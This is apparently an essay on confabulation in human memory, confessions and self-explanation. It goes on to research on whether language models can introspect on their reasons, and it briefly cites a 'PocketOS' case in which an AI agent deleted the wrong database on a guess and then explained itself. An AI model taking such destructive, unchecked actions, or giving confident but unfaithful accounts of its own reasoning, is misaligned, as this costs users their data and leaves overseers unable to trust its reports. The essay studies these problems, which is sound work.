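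In some experiments even the difference in confidence disappears. Loftus, Donders and colleagues showed slides of a burglary to 542 people, then gave them written accounts that misstated some details. On a later test that offered the misinformation as an option, people who chose it answered as quickly and confidently as they did from genuine memories. By contrast, when witnesses recall a film in their own words, delays have been found to mark errors. The type of test may explain the difference. Someone who only has to choose an answer doesn't need to describe the object, so a memory with little detail may not slow them down.

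Schooler and colleagues offer two other reasons why their misled students were less confident than those in earlier studies. The earlier studies mostly changed one object into another, such as a yield sign into a stop sign, and an altered object may be easier to imagine than one added to an empty place. They also showed each slide for about three seconds instead of eight, so people with real memories had less information to draw on.

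### False memories of committing a crime

Misremembering a yield sign in a stranger's accident is a minor error. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to persuade young adults that they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon as adolescents, and that the police had become involved.

The researchers first got permission to contact the people who had raised the participants. An interviewer then told each participant about the invented crime, including where it happened and which friend had been there. Over three interviews, the participant tried to recover the memory by methods such as imagining the event and mentally returning to the scene. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Can Be Convinced They Committed a Crime That Never Happened*, Shaw says that producing a false memory takes only three hours in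 a friendly setting, with an interviewer who introduces a few wrong details and uses poor techniques for retrieving memories.

Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 people in the crime condition (70%) as having a false memory of the crime. To count, a participant had to give at least ten details in the last interview and say afterward that they had believed the crime really happened. The false accounts contained the same kinds of complex and sensory detail as accounts of true events. The students' descriptions of the suggested yield sign were short on sensory detail, possibly because the students had read one question, while Shaw and Porter's participants had spent hours imagining the event.

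Shaw and Porter's paper contained some numerical errors. According to the British Psychological Society, Shaw attributed them to imprecise rounding and missing spreadsheet cells and issued a correction, and the main findings did not change. The paper's definition of a false memory is a bigger problem. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017) argue in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* that Shaw and Porter grouped people who seemed to remember the crime with people who only accepted that it had happened and speculated about it.

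Wade and colleagues had two trained judges, who didn't know what the reanalysis was meant to test, reclassify the original interview reports. Using Shaw and Porter's own criteria, the judges classified 70% of participants as having false memories. They then applied two other sets of criteria that separate remembering from believing. Under one set, 30% had false memories and another 43% described images without seeming to experience them as memories. Under the other, 26% had false memories and 43% accepted the event without remembering it. These false-memory rates of 30% and 26% are close to the 22% found across 423 reports from similar studies, in which researchers suggested invented childhood events to adults.

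Ordinary readers shared the narrower definition of a false memory. Wade and colleagues also asked 316 members of the public to read transcripts that Shaw and Porter had counted as false memories, and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the participant had experienced remembering the event. The average ratings in the two experiments were 66 and 52 for transcripts that the new judges also classed as false memories, and 17 and 22 for those they classed as only false beliefs.

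The reanalysis found fewer false memories, but it also shows that people can give detailed accounts of events they don't seem to remember. By Shaw and Porter's criteria, 25 of the 30 people gave at least ten details about a crime that never happened, including four who later said they hadn't believed in it. At most nine seemed to remember the crime. So at least 16 gave a detailed account without even a false memory, apparently by speculating or going along with the interviewer.

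### False evidence and false belief

Suspects under interrogation face more pressure than anyone in these experiments. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on why innocent people confess and divides false confessions into three types. Some people volunteer a confession, often to protect somebody else. Others know they are innocent but comply to escape the interrogation or gain something they think the police have promised. In the third type, called internalized, the suspect comes to believe the accusation.

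Peter Reilly, whose case they describe, went through this change within hours. In 1973, when he was 18, he found his mother beaten to death. The police interrogated him and told him he had failed a polygraph test, which they said was infallible. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still, he described a vivid memory of slashing her throat with a razor. That memory was a confabulation, a false account that fills a gap without intent to deceive. Reilly was convicted but exonerated soon afterward. His account had grown more vivid and less accurate, and someone who heard only the final version would not have known about his doubts.

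In 1996, Kassin and Kiechel tested whether false evidence can have this effect. They gave people a computer task and told them not to press a certain key. The experimenter then accused each person of pressing it and crashing the computer. Nobody had, and people initially denied it. In some sessions, an assistant posing as another participant claimed to have seen them hit the key. When there was a false witness, 94% signed a confession, compared with 48% when there wasn't. Some of those who signed also came to believe they were guilty.

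The obvious objection is that people often hit wrong keys without noticing, so it was reasonable to accept a witness's word. Signing the confession also had few consequences. Researchers who work with police object more generally that student volunteers in staged exercises face nothing like a murder charge.

Later experiments partly address this. The false evidence effect persisted when a confession had a financial cost and when the accusation was cheating in violation of a university honor code, which is hard to do by accident. In 2009, Nash and Wade used doctored video that appeared to show participants stealing from the bank in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had stolen the money. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Catlin and colleagues estimated that false evidence multiplies the odds of a false confession by 2.9 compared with direct questioning, and by 4.3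 compared with interviews designed to gather information.

The experiments make a strong case that false evidence can cause false confessions, but they can't show how often this happens in police stations. Signing a statement about a keystroke also requires almost no story, so researchers have had to examine real cases to find out how false confessions come to contain convincing stories.

### Details that only the culprit could know

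Brandon Garrett, the law professor who collected the trial records used in the eyewitness debate, also studied the confessions of people later cleared by DNA tests. For *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), he found trial or pretrial records for 38 of the first 40 such people. According to the police, 36 of the 38 had given specific details of how the crime occurred. The other two gave none, and one of them, Freddie Peacock, could tell the police only "I did it, I did it." In 27 cases, detectives stressed that the details were corroborated or had never been public.

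*Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) added 26 newer cases, bringing the total to 62 of 66 confessions (94%) with supposed inside information. Since the people who confessed were innocent, nearly all of that information must have come from outside. Garrett calls this contamination and thinks it usually happened through the interrogation.

Jeffrey Deskovic's case shows how contamination can become evidence. Deskovic was 17 when a jury convicted him of raping and murdering a classmate. Police had questioned him many times, and in one session they turned a tape recorder on and off, recording only 35 minutes. He reportedly drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that the police had never made public, and said he had hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle. Police testified that they searched the area the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap.

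DNA tests had excluded Deskovic before the trial. The prosecutor nonetheless told the jury that the police had kept their findings secret so that nobody could later claim to have learned them from detectives or rumors. Deskovic spent more than 15 years in prison before new tests matched another man, who confessed. A later inquiry by the district attorney's office concluded that the police had either told Deskovic the facts, perhaps inadvertently, or spread them around the community through their questioning at his school. Garrett thinks it far more likely that the police told him.

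The prosecutor's argument would have been good if the details had been secret, because a suspect who volunteers an unpublished fact probably does know something about the crime. But the argument depends on where the fact came from, and a written confession usually contains the answers without the questions that led to them.

Police can reveal facts about a crime deliberately, but Kassin and colleagues also describe several ways to do it by accident. An officer may ask the suspect a leading question, show them photographs or take them to the scene. An officer who is sure the suspect is guilty may also talk freely about the crime, assuming the suspect already knows the facts. Interrogation manuals tell officers to withhold such facts so they can use them to test whether a suspect is guilty. If an officer has revealed one without realizing it, they will mistake the suspect's knowledge of it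 for evidence of guilt.

A confession can also change when the investigators' theory does. Jamie Lee Peterson first confessed to acting alone when he killed a woman. After DNA tests excluded him, he confessed to killing her with another man. His lawyer pointed out at trial that nobody had discussed a second attacker before the test results came back. The revised confession fit the evidence better because the police knew more by then.

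Only one of the 66 people, Johnny Williams, had his whole interrogation recorded. He first said that he didn't remember and had been high. The officers falsely told him that they had him on video and that his DNA matched, and he eventually said, "I guess I did it." They tried to get details of the crime from him but got nothing substantial. One case can't establish that recording prevents contamination, but it suggests what a false confession contains when the suspect has no details to repeat. It also shows that a halting account can be completely false.

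Garrett's 94% probably overstates how often false confessions contain inside information. Everyone in his sample was convicted, and a detailed confession is more likely to produce a conviction than a vague one. The police may also drop a case when a suspect's confession contains nothing they can match to the crime. The cases do show that accurate detail is weak evidence of guilt if the suspect could have learned it from the police. They don't show that detail is a sign of falsehood, because Garrett had no comparison group of true confessions, which presumably contain plenty of accurate details too.

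False confessions can also contain material that nobody could check against a crime scene. Kassin and colleagues review a 2013 study in which Appleby, Hasel and Kassin analyzed 20 false confessions. All 20 described sights and sounds from the crime. Nineteen mentioned other people, such as witnesses or supposed accomplices, and 16 recounted things the victim had said. Eight expressed sorrow or remorse, or apologized. Korey Wise, whom DNA evidence later cleared in the Central Park jogger case, said, "This was my first rape, and it's going to be my last." Remorse makes a confession more moving, but an innocent person can express it without knowing anything about the crime.

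Other evidence may seem to confirm a false confession when it actually depends on that confession. In a 2016 experiment by Marion and colleagues, participants shared a room with someone whom the experimenter later accused of stealing from the office next door. 95% of participants continued to support this person's alibi after hearing that the person had denied the theft, but only 45% did after hearing that the person had confessed. An investigator checking the confession against these witnesses would find fewer people who contradicted it, but only because the witnesses had heard about the confession.

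It is also unclear where the details in the PocketOS confession came from. The rules it quoted were real, but the agent may have copied them from its instructions. A user's question can also introduce details or accusations, as an interrogator's can.

### Hesitation as a sign of honesty

In Schooler and colleagues' experiments, hedges were more common in false descriptions, but psychologists who assess whether a witness is lying often treat some kinds of hesitation as signs of truth. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), an assessor checks a transcript for features that are supposed to be more common in true statements. These include unprompted self-corrections, admissions of not remembering something, and a lot of detail. The method grew out of the work of Udo Undeutsch, who expected truthful statements to have "concreteness" and a "wealth of detailed description" (quoted by Schooler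 and colleagues).

CBCA therefore gives credit for one property of fluent accounts and two of halting ones. This makes sense if the alternative to truth is a lie. Liars have to make up every detail and keep the story consistent, so they have a reason to keep it simple. They may also avoid correcting themselves or admitting gaps in order to seem credible. Someone describing a real experience has more detail to draw on and less reason to hide corrections and gaps.

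Schooler and colleagues note that Undeutsch was concerned with witnesses who may be unwilling to tell the truth, whereas their own misled students were unable to. A student who wrote "I believe there was a yield sign" wasn't trying to hide anything, and the hedge probably reflected a weak image or real doubt. The same hedge can be evidence both that a speaker is honest and that the speaker is wrong, so a cue tested on liars may fail or even reverse with people who are sincerely mistaken.

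Some kinds of hesitation are also more informative than others. A witness who says "I think the sign was red" expresses doubt but still makes a claim. Saying "I don't remember the color" makes no claim about the color, so it can't add a false one. A correction replaces one claim with another, which may be better or worse. CBCA scoring favors admitted gaps and corrections, while Schooler and colleagues counted hedges, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

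Detail can also mislead as a sign of honesty because it may not come from the speaker. A suspect who falsely confesses just to end an interrogation is lying, but the police may have invented most of the details. A suspect who has come to believe the false accusation may repeat the same details without lying. An assessor who counted details in either confession would mistake things the police had said for evidence of the suspect's honesty. The assessor needs a complete recording of the interrogation to count only the details that the suspect mentioned first.

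## Can people sincerely give reasons that did not move them?

People can remember exactly what they did and still be wrong about why they did it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that this is common, and that people don't notice because giving a wrong reason feels just like giving a right one.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found the effect in their best-known experiment by accident. In what looked like a consumer survey at a store, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. Nisbett and Wilson had tried and failed to influence people's choices through smell, but they noticed that people favored the pairs on the right, choosing the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost.

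When the interviewers asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned the stockings' position on the table. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that, unlike knit, weave or sheerness, a place on a table doesn't sound like a reason for liking stockings.

They concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Position may also have affected the shoppers' choice through something they did notice. A shopper who felt the pairs from left to right might have found the last one slightly softer because it was freshest in mind. "It felt softer" would then be a true report of one step between position and choice, even though the stockings did not differ in softness.

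An older experiment is harder to explain this way. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had shown to be useless. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the swinging cord hadn't.

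Most of Maier's participants gave brief explanations, such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor gave more detail. He said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys in trees, and that the solution had come to him complete. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had this image and that it may have helped. But his account left out the moving cord, as the short answers did.

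### Reasons anyone could have given

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behavior by judging which causes would be plausible, not by consulting a record of what caused it. These judgments rely on their culture's shared theories about behavior. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked only that his worst enemies weren't there.

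Such a reason can easily be correct. If a stranger punches someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and rightly cite the punch, but anyone who heard the story would give the same reason. A correct reason therefore doesn't show that people have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an observer couldn't infer. Nisbett and Wilson propose the stricter test of whether people explain their own behavior more accurately than observers do.

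Nisbett and Bellows ran this test with women who read a job application from a woman applying to be a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at her interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers saw only a one-line description of each fact and guessed how it would influence the ratings.

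| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the real influences | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |

Readers were very accurate about intelligence, where the culture is clear about what should count, but observers did just as well (.98). For the other qualities, readers' reports closely matched observers' guesses and had little to do with what had influenced the ratings. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers, so the ones near zero are very imprecise. The influences are also averages across groups, so the experiment can't show which readers were wrong about themselves.

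Nisbett and Wilson observe that people are usually stumped when asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name, but fluent when asked why they like someone. Their theory would explain this, since people have many theories about liking and almost none about recall. They also predict that people will feel certain when the candidate causes are few, salient and plausible, whether or not any of them had an effect. If so, a confident explanation mainly indicates that a plausible theory was available. They offer no data for this prediction and, somewhat awkwardly, support it by appealing to introspection.

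They also caution that their error rates don't carry over to everyday life, because they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Even so, their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. They acknowledge that people might do better with training or if interrupted in the middle of a decision.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

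Some striking false reasons come from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw, visible only to his speaking left hemisphere, and a snow scene, visible only to the right. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no access to the snow scene, but most people's hemispheres are connected, so his case may not apply to them. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write that researchers recognize confabulation in patients because it conflicts with obvious facts. Ordinary people's false reasons sound sensible, so researchers need some other way to identify them.

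In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

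Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed and could pick out the photograph raises the figure to at most 26%. Using less similar faces did not affect how often people noticed. In the remaining cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he had picked her for her dark hair. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling.

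The researchers then compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones. Raters who didn't know which were which scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for certainty, specificity and emotionality. The averages were 3.3, 3.1 and 3.5, with no significant difference between real and swapped choices on any measure. The explanations didn't differ in length either, or in how often people gave no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations, so a listener who relied on this cue would detect few swaps.

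The 2006 paper looked for subtler differences in 391 explanations from a new experiment with 80 people, leaving out the swaps that participants had noticed. Half the participants simply gave their reasons, averaging about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged the others to keep talking for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words.

| Frequency per 100 words | Short, real choice | Short, swapped | Long, real choice | Long, swapped |
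|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Fillers such as "um" | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Silences over half a second | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Nouns | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. In the long explanations, people used fewer nouns and fewer positive adjectives after a swap. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. With more than 30 measures, a few such results are likely by chance, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of measures. The same kind of analysis found over twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so it was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

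The researchers' test compares every real explanation with every swapped one, so its results convert to AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For hedges, the AUROC is about 0.50 in short explanations and 0.53 in long ones. Nouns and positive adjectives reach about 0.60 in the long ones. The margin of error is roughly ±0.08, which is consistent with a weak cue but not a strong one. Hedges and silences were slightly more common after a swap in both conditions, so there may be a small real difference, but it would be of little use to a listener.

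This is the closest human test of whether the form of an explanation reveals its truth, but although the researchers know that the swapped explanations concern a choice nobody made, they don't know that the real explanations are true. If people also work out their reasons for real choices from shared theories, the two sets look alike because both contain a lot of confabulation. Johansson and colleagues call this the radical reading of their results. On a more modest reading, the reasons for real choices are mostly true, and people can produce equally convincing ones when there is nothing true to report. On either reading, a confident, specific explanation would not be good evidence that the person giving it knows the cause.

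### Did people really not notice?

James Moore and Patrick Haggard, who wrote a commentary on the 2006 paper, suggest that participants may have suspected a swap but not wanted to say so. They also doubt that anyone cares much about which of two strangers is prettier. People might be much harder to fool about a moral decision.

In their reply, Johansson and colleagues point to how surprised many participants were when they learned about the trick. In 2005, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a swap. The researchers had also tried the trick on supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Most shoppers missed even the swap from cinnamon apple jam to bitter grapefruit. People have preferences about jam and tea, though neither is a moral issue. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that in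 later experiments many people missed the swaps even when researchers took attention, engagement and social pressure into account. A 2026 study tried similar swaps on people who label data for AI systems, and on language models.

### Asking "how" instead of "why"

In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered a broader defense of verbal reports, arguing that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to or were a moment ago. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in their head can say "340" as they reach it, because they are holding that number in mind. But people can't report something they never attended to, and if asked about it, they will infer an answer instead. Asking people for reasons also invites them to theorize, and asking them to justify each step as they work can change how they do the task.

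By this standard, the shoppers' answers about stockings were bound to be unreliable, since position had probably never occurred to them as a reason. The disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson is narrower than it looks, because they also accept that people know what they attended to and can describe intermediate results, such as the professor's monkeys. But they deny that people can observe the process that leads from one result to the next. A think-aloud report can therefore list someone's thoughts accurately and still omit what caused their choice.

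Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether better questions would help. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students, using three swaps for each. After two of the swaps, the interviewer asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, the interviewer kept the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student to recall the moment of choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never why they had chosen the face.

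Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview (20 of 25) and 33% without one (16 of 48), a big improvement, especially after such a long delay. However, these totals include students who identified the photograph only after the researchers revealed the trick. Immediate detection was 32% with the interview and 10% without it. The interviewers also knew which photographs were swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues considered preventing this but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original experiment. They checked that the interviewers hadn't suggested anything about the faces, but this doesn't rule out influence through tone or manner.

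Detecting a swap shows that a student remembered the face, not that the student knew what had caused the choice. The stocking shoppers also knew which pair they had picked. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the students' descriptions of how they chose are reliable too, because they drew on the same memory. Some evidence supports this, since choices that students described as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for those they described as difficult. But someone can remember how long they hesitated, and even where they looked, without knowing what made one face more attractive.

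The experiment suggests another reason why explanations of real and swapped choices look so similar. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people who are asked "why" comment on the photograph in front of them without trying to remember the choice. In the guided interviews, the students looked away into space. The interviewers took this, along with slower speech and silences between words, as a sign that someone was recalling the experience.

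In the eyewitness experiments, by contrast, pauses were more common in wrong statements. Both patterns could hold, because a pause can mean that a memory is hard to find or only that the speaker is looking for one. Among people who are trying to remember, those who struggle are more likely to be wrong. But someone who explains a choice without pausing may not be consulting memory at all. Petitmengin and colleagues used pauses to judge how an interview was going but didn't test whether accounts with more pauses were more accurate.

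## What does a language model draw on when it explains itself?

When people explain a choice, it is hard to tell whether they are remembering their reasons or working out likely ones. The same is true of language models, but they are easier to experiment on. A model can reread everything it wrote, word for word, and researchers can change its internal state and see whether its explanation changes too.

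### Transcript, general knowledge and privileged access

When a language model explains itself, it can draw on the transcript, which is all the text in its current context, including its own earlier replies and commands. It can also draw on general knowledge from training about how people and programs usually do things. Finally, it might draw on privileged access to the computation behind an earlier reply, which the transcript doesn't record.

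The PocketOS confession could draw on all three sources. The agent could copy the name of the `volumeDelete` command from its transcript. "I guessed" could come from either of the other two sources and would read the same either way. It may come from general knowledge, since anyone who deletes the wrong database has probably assumed something without checking, or from privileged access, if the internal state that led to the command affected what the agent wrote later.

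A model's explanation reads equally smoothly whatever its source, because a single process writes all of it. The model typically does about as much computation for a token it copies from a log as for one it makes up. A witness who can't remember something may have to stop and think, but nothing comparable forces a model to slow down. Models have also learned from many explanations by people, and Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such text gives them "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are.

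Researchers therefore need experiments to find out where an explanation came from. If another model can give the same explanation from the same transcript, the explanation is not evidence of privileged access. The observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment served the same purpose as this second model.

Lindsey sets out stricter requirements for a report about an internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) is right, but it learned this in training and would write it whatever its internal state. The state must also influence the report from inside the network, so it isn't enough for a model that keeps writing about bread to read its own text and conclude that it is preoccupied with bread.

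Finally, the model must recognize the state before reporting it. If researchers stimulated a network to produce the word "love", it might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognized anything. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models recognize their states in this way.

### The secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two models whose weights are public, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with a guessing game in which the transcript didn't contain the answer. Each model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The software wrote "DONE" on the model's behalf and later prompted it to say which option it had chosen.

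The models' answers ranged across the ten options, so the choices they reported can't have existed at the time of "DONE". In effect, the models made those choices when they answered the later question. A model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, which was identical in every run. If the state had contained a choice of 7, it would have contained that choice every time. One run could end in "3" and another in "7" only because the software picks the answer's tokens partly at random.

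To check whether the models were just bad at remembering secrets, Shkolnikov also ran the game with a real secret. When the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of their answer probability. When asked in a separate test for the number listed under the option, both models gave it correctly in all 160 cases. In another version, a model picked an option and the software added the pick to the transcript. The model's later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time.

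Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. Once a pick was in the transcript, they justified it. When the instructions had also supplied a reason (that the option was even-numbered), the models gave that reason. So they could report a reason accurately if the text contained one, but they also produced one if it didn't. Similarly, people who were holding the wrong photograph gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

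Researchers can mistake such answers for memories. Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as drift in the models' beliefs. Shkolnikov found that answers drifted similarly when the models had no earlier choice to remember, and almost not at all when they had one.

The argument rules out a choice that differed from run to run, but the state after "DONE" may still have favored the same options each time. A model that wrote a number in a private chain of thought before replying would also have made a real choice, and could report it later if that text was still available. The PocketOS agent may have been in the state it described, but its later account is weak evidence of this, because a model can describe an earlier state that never existed.

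### The schoolbook method

A model is especially likely to draw on general knowledge to explain itself when there is a standard way to do the task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how a Claude model added two small numbers. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while a parallel pathway found its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

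Scientific American calls this a textbook explanation that did not mirror the model's inner workings. It quotes Anthropic's Lindsey as saying "maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either".

The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a reader can't tell this from the text because the steps are valid and lead to the right sum. A model can learn from textbooks how people describe addition and from examples how to get sums right, but the method it learns need not match the description.

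The case also shows why a very clear explanation may deserve suspicion, because anyone who went to school could have given this one without seeing the model work.

### Predicting its own behavior

If a model has privileged access, it should be able to predict its own behavior better than others can. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this with four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word in its own reply, such as the fifth, without writing the reply first.
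- It predicts which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, without doing the reasoning.
- It reads one of its own replies and works out which of five versions of a question produced it.
- It writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

The researchers then had other models make the same judgments about each model. On average, models judged themselves more accurately than other models judged them (p = 0.021), but even the best model on the word task was right only about 60% of the time.

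When predicting what it would choose in a dilemma after reasoning, a model could just give its immediate answer. The researchers checked for this shortcut and found that it didn't explain the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were closer to the choices the model made after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

These results are good evidence that models have some advantage in predicting themselves, but the advantage may not come from access to their internal states. Someone might predict an identical twin's taste in music better than a stranger could, just by consulting their own taste. Song and colleagues found that models generally predict similar models better. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. Lindsey, who discusses their work, prefers to call this ability self-modeling and reserves "introspection"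 for access to internal states.

Predicting a choice is also different from explaining it. The women who rated job applicants could presumably have predicted their own ratings fairly well, but they were often wrong about what had influenced those ratings.

### Injected concepts

To test whether a model has access to its internal states, researchers need to know what those states contain, so Lindsey inserted a known concept into them. Each layer of a network produces long lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. Adding this pattern to the model's activations while it works on something else makes it more likely to mention bread. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests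 Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the technique to neurosurgery.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. If it mentioned the concept first, it might have inferred the injection from an odd word in its own reply.

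The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's public versions of Claude almost never claimed to detect one, and there were no false positives in 100 trials of the main test. According to VentureBeat, Lindsey said the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because the models had not been trained on this task and had to detect the injection in a single pass through the network.

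The low rate of false positives makes guessing an unlikely explanation, but an injection might cause a "yes" without the model detecting it. For example, it might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to have detected a thought about bread would be the easiest way to do that. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

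False positives were much more common in some other models. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusing requests, with less emphasis on honesty and avoiding harm. Some of these often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Models trained only to predict text also had fairly high false positive rates, and none did better than chance. A model's claim to have noticed something can therefore depend as much on its training as on what is happening inside it.

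Even a successful report can contain invented details. In one trial, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness or shouting, but added that it was "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. In other trials, the model described emotional reactions to the injection. Lindsey says the experiment can verify only the detection and the basic concept, and that the rest, including these vivid details, may be embellishment.

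The ability also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested the model had recognized what was happening. People who ask a chatbot about its reasons rarely tell it how its internal states might have changed, so they may get even less than the 20% figure suggests.

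### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether that was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

The model could have concluded from the transcript alone that "bread" was unintended, because the word obviously didn't fit the sentence. Lindsey tested this by leaving the text unchanged and adding the pattern for bread to the model's activations from before the reply. The model then often accepted the word as intentional. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, and not just on whether the word made sense.

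This is some of the best evidence that a model can use privileged access when it discusses its own behavior, but it also shows how limited that access is. The model took responsibility for a word it hadn't chosen and made up a reason for it. Lindsey gives two examples of these false reasons from Opus 4.1. In one, the model confidently stated a plausible reason. In the other, it started to explain why it had said "bread", seemed to recognize that the explanation was bizarre, and retreated from it.

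The result also has a simpler explanation. Models constantly predict what should come next, and the injected pattern may have made "bread" look like a natural continuation of the text. The model could then check the word against its earlier prediction without representing that prediction as its own intention. It would still be using information that isn't in the transcript, but this narrow ability might not extend to the causes of more complicated actions.

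### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the concept injection experiment with two large open-weight models and 821 concepts. Both models detected an injection much more often than they identified the injected concept. The table counts only coherent replies and gives the rates for the layer with the best result.

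| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models. If they had partly recognized the injected concepts, they should have guessed related ones, such as "cake" for "bread". They seem to have detected that something was unusual and then made up what it was.

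Other experiments support this interpretation. In the original conversation, the model acknowledged the instructions with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald put a clue in the transcript by replacing this reply with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." The clue raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by as much as 17.7 percentage points, depending on the layer, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. When the researchers gave the clue without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one. A model can therefore use privileged access to detect that something is wrong and its transcript to guess what it might be.

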